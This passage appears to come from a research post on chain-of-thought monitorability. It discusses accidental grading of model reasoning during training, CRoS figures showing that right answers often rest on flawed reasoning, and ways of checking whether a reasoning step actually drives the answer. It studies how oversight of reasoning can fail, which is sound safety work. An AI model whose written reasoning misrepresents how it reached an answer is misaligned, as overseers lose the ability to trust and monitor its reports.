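Developers have found it difficult to keep graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticised Anthropic for failing to do this and praised OpenAI for seemingly succeeding. But OpenAI also discovered that graders had seen the reasoning in some of its training, as Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses. OpenAI found no clear damage to monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with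 its analysis. These incidents are weak evidence of what would happen if a PRM deliberately rewarded every step.

### Errors that nobody penalises

If no grader sees the reasoning, training does not directly penalise errors that still lead to the right final answer. *CRoS* shows how common such errors can be by using another language model to judge whether the reasoning behind each right answer was correct.

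| Training | Right answer, % | Right answer and correct reasoning, % | Share of right answers with correct reasoning, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 15.3 | 43 |
| Right answers only | 44.2 | 18.8 | 43 |
| Right answers + scrambling reward | 45.8 | 19.4 | 42 |

Both kinds of training made right answers more common, but the share of those answers with correct reasoning hardly changed. The judge, a model with 8 billion parameters, will have made mistakes, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, there is no sign in these figures that rewarding either right answers or the causal role of the reasoning made the reasoning behind a right answer more reliable. This matters most to people who use the steps themselves, such as students following a worked solution.

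One compromise is to train a PRM on human labels and use it only to check the policy's reasoning, not to train the policy. A high score would then be evidence that people would accept the steps, though the PRM's false-positive rate would limit the strength of that evidence. Developers would also have to avoid repeatedly revising the policy's training to improve the score, since that would indirectly select for high scores.

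To learn whether a step affects the answer, the overseer also has to test the policy. In the markers solution, they could change "48 − 18 = 30" to "48 − 18 = 33" and let the policy continue. If it answers 11, it used the altered step. If it still answers 10, it may have corrected the error or may never have needed the step. Repeating the test without allowing further written reasoning would help distinguish these two cases.
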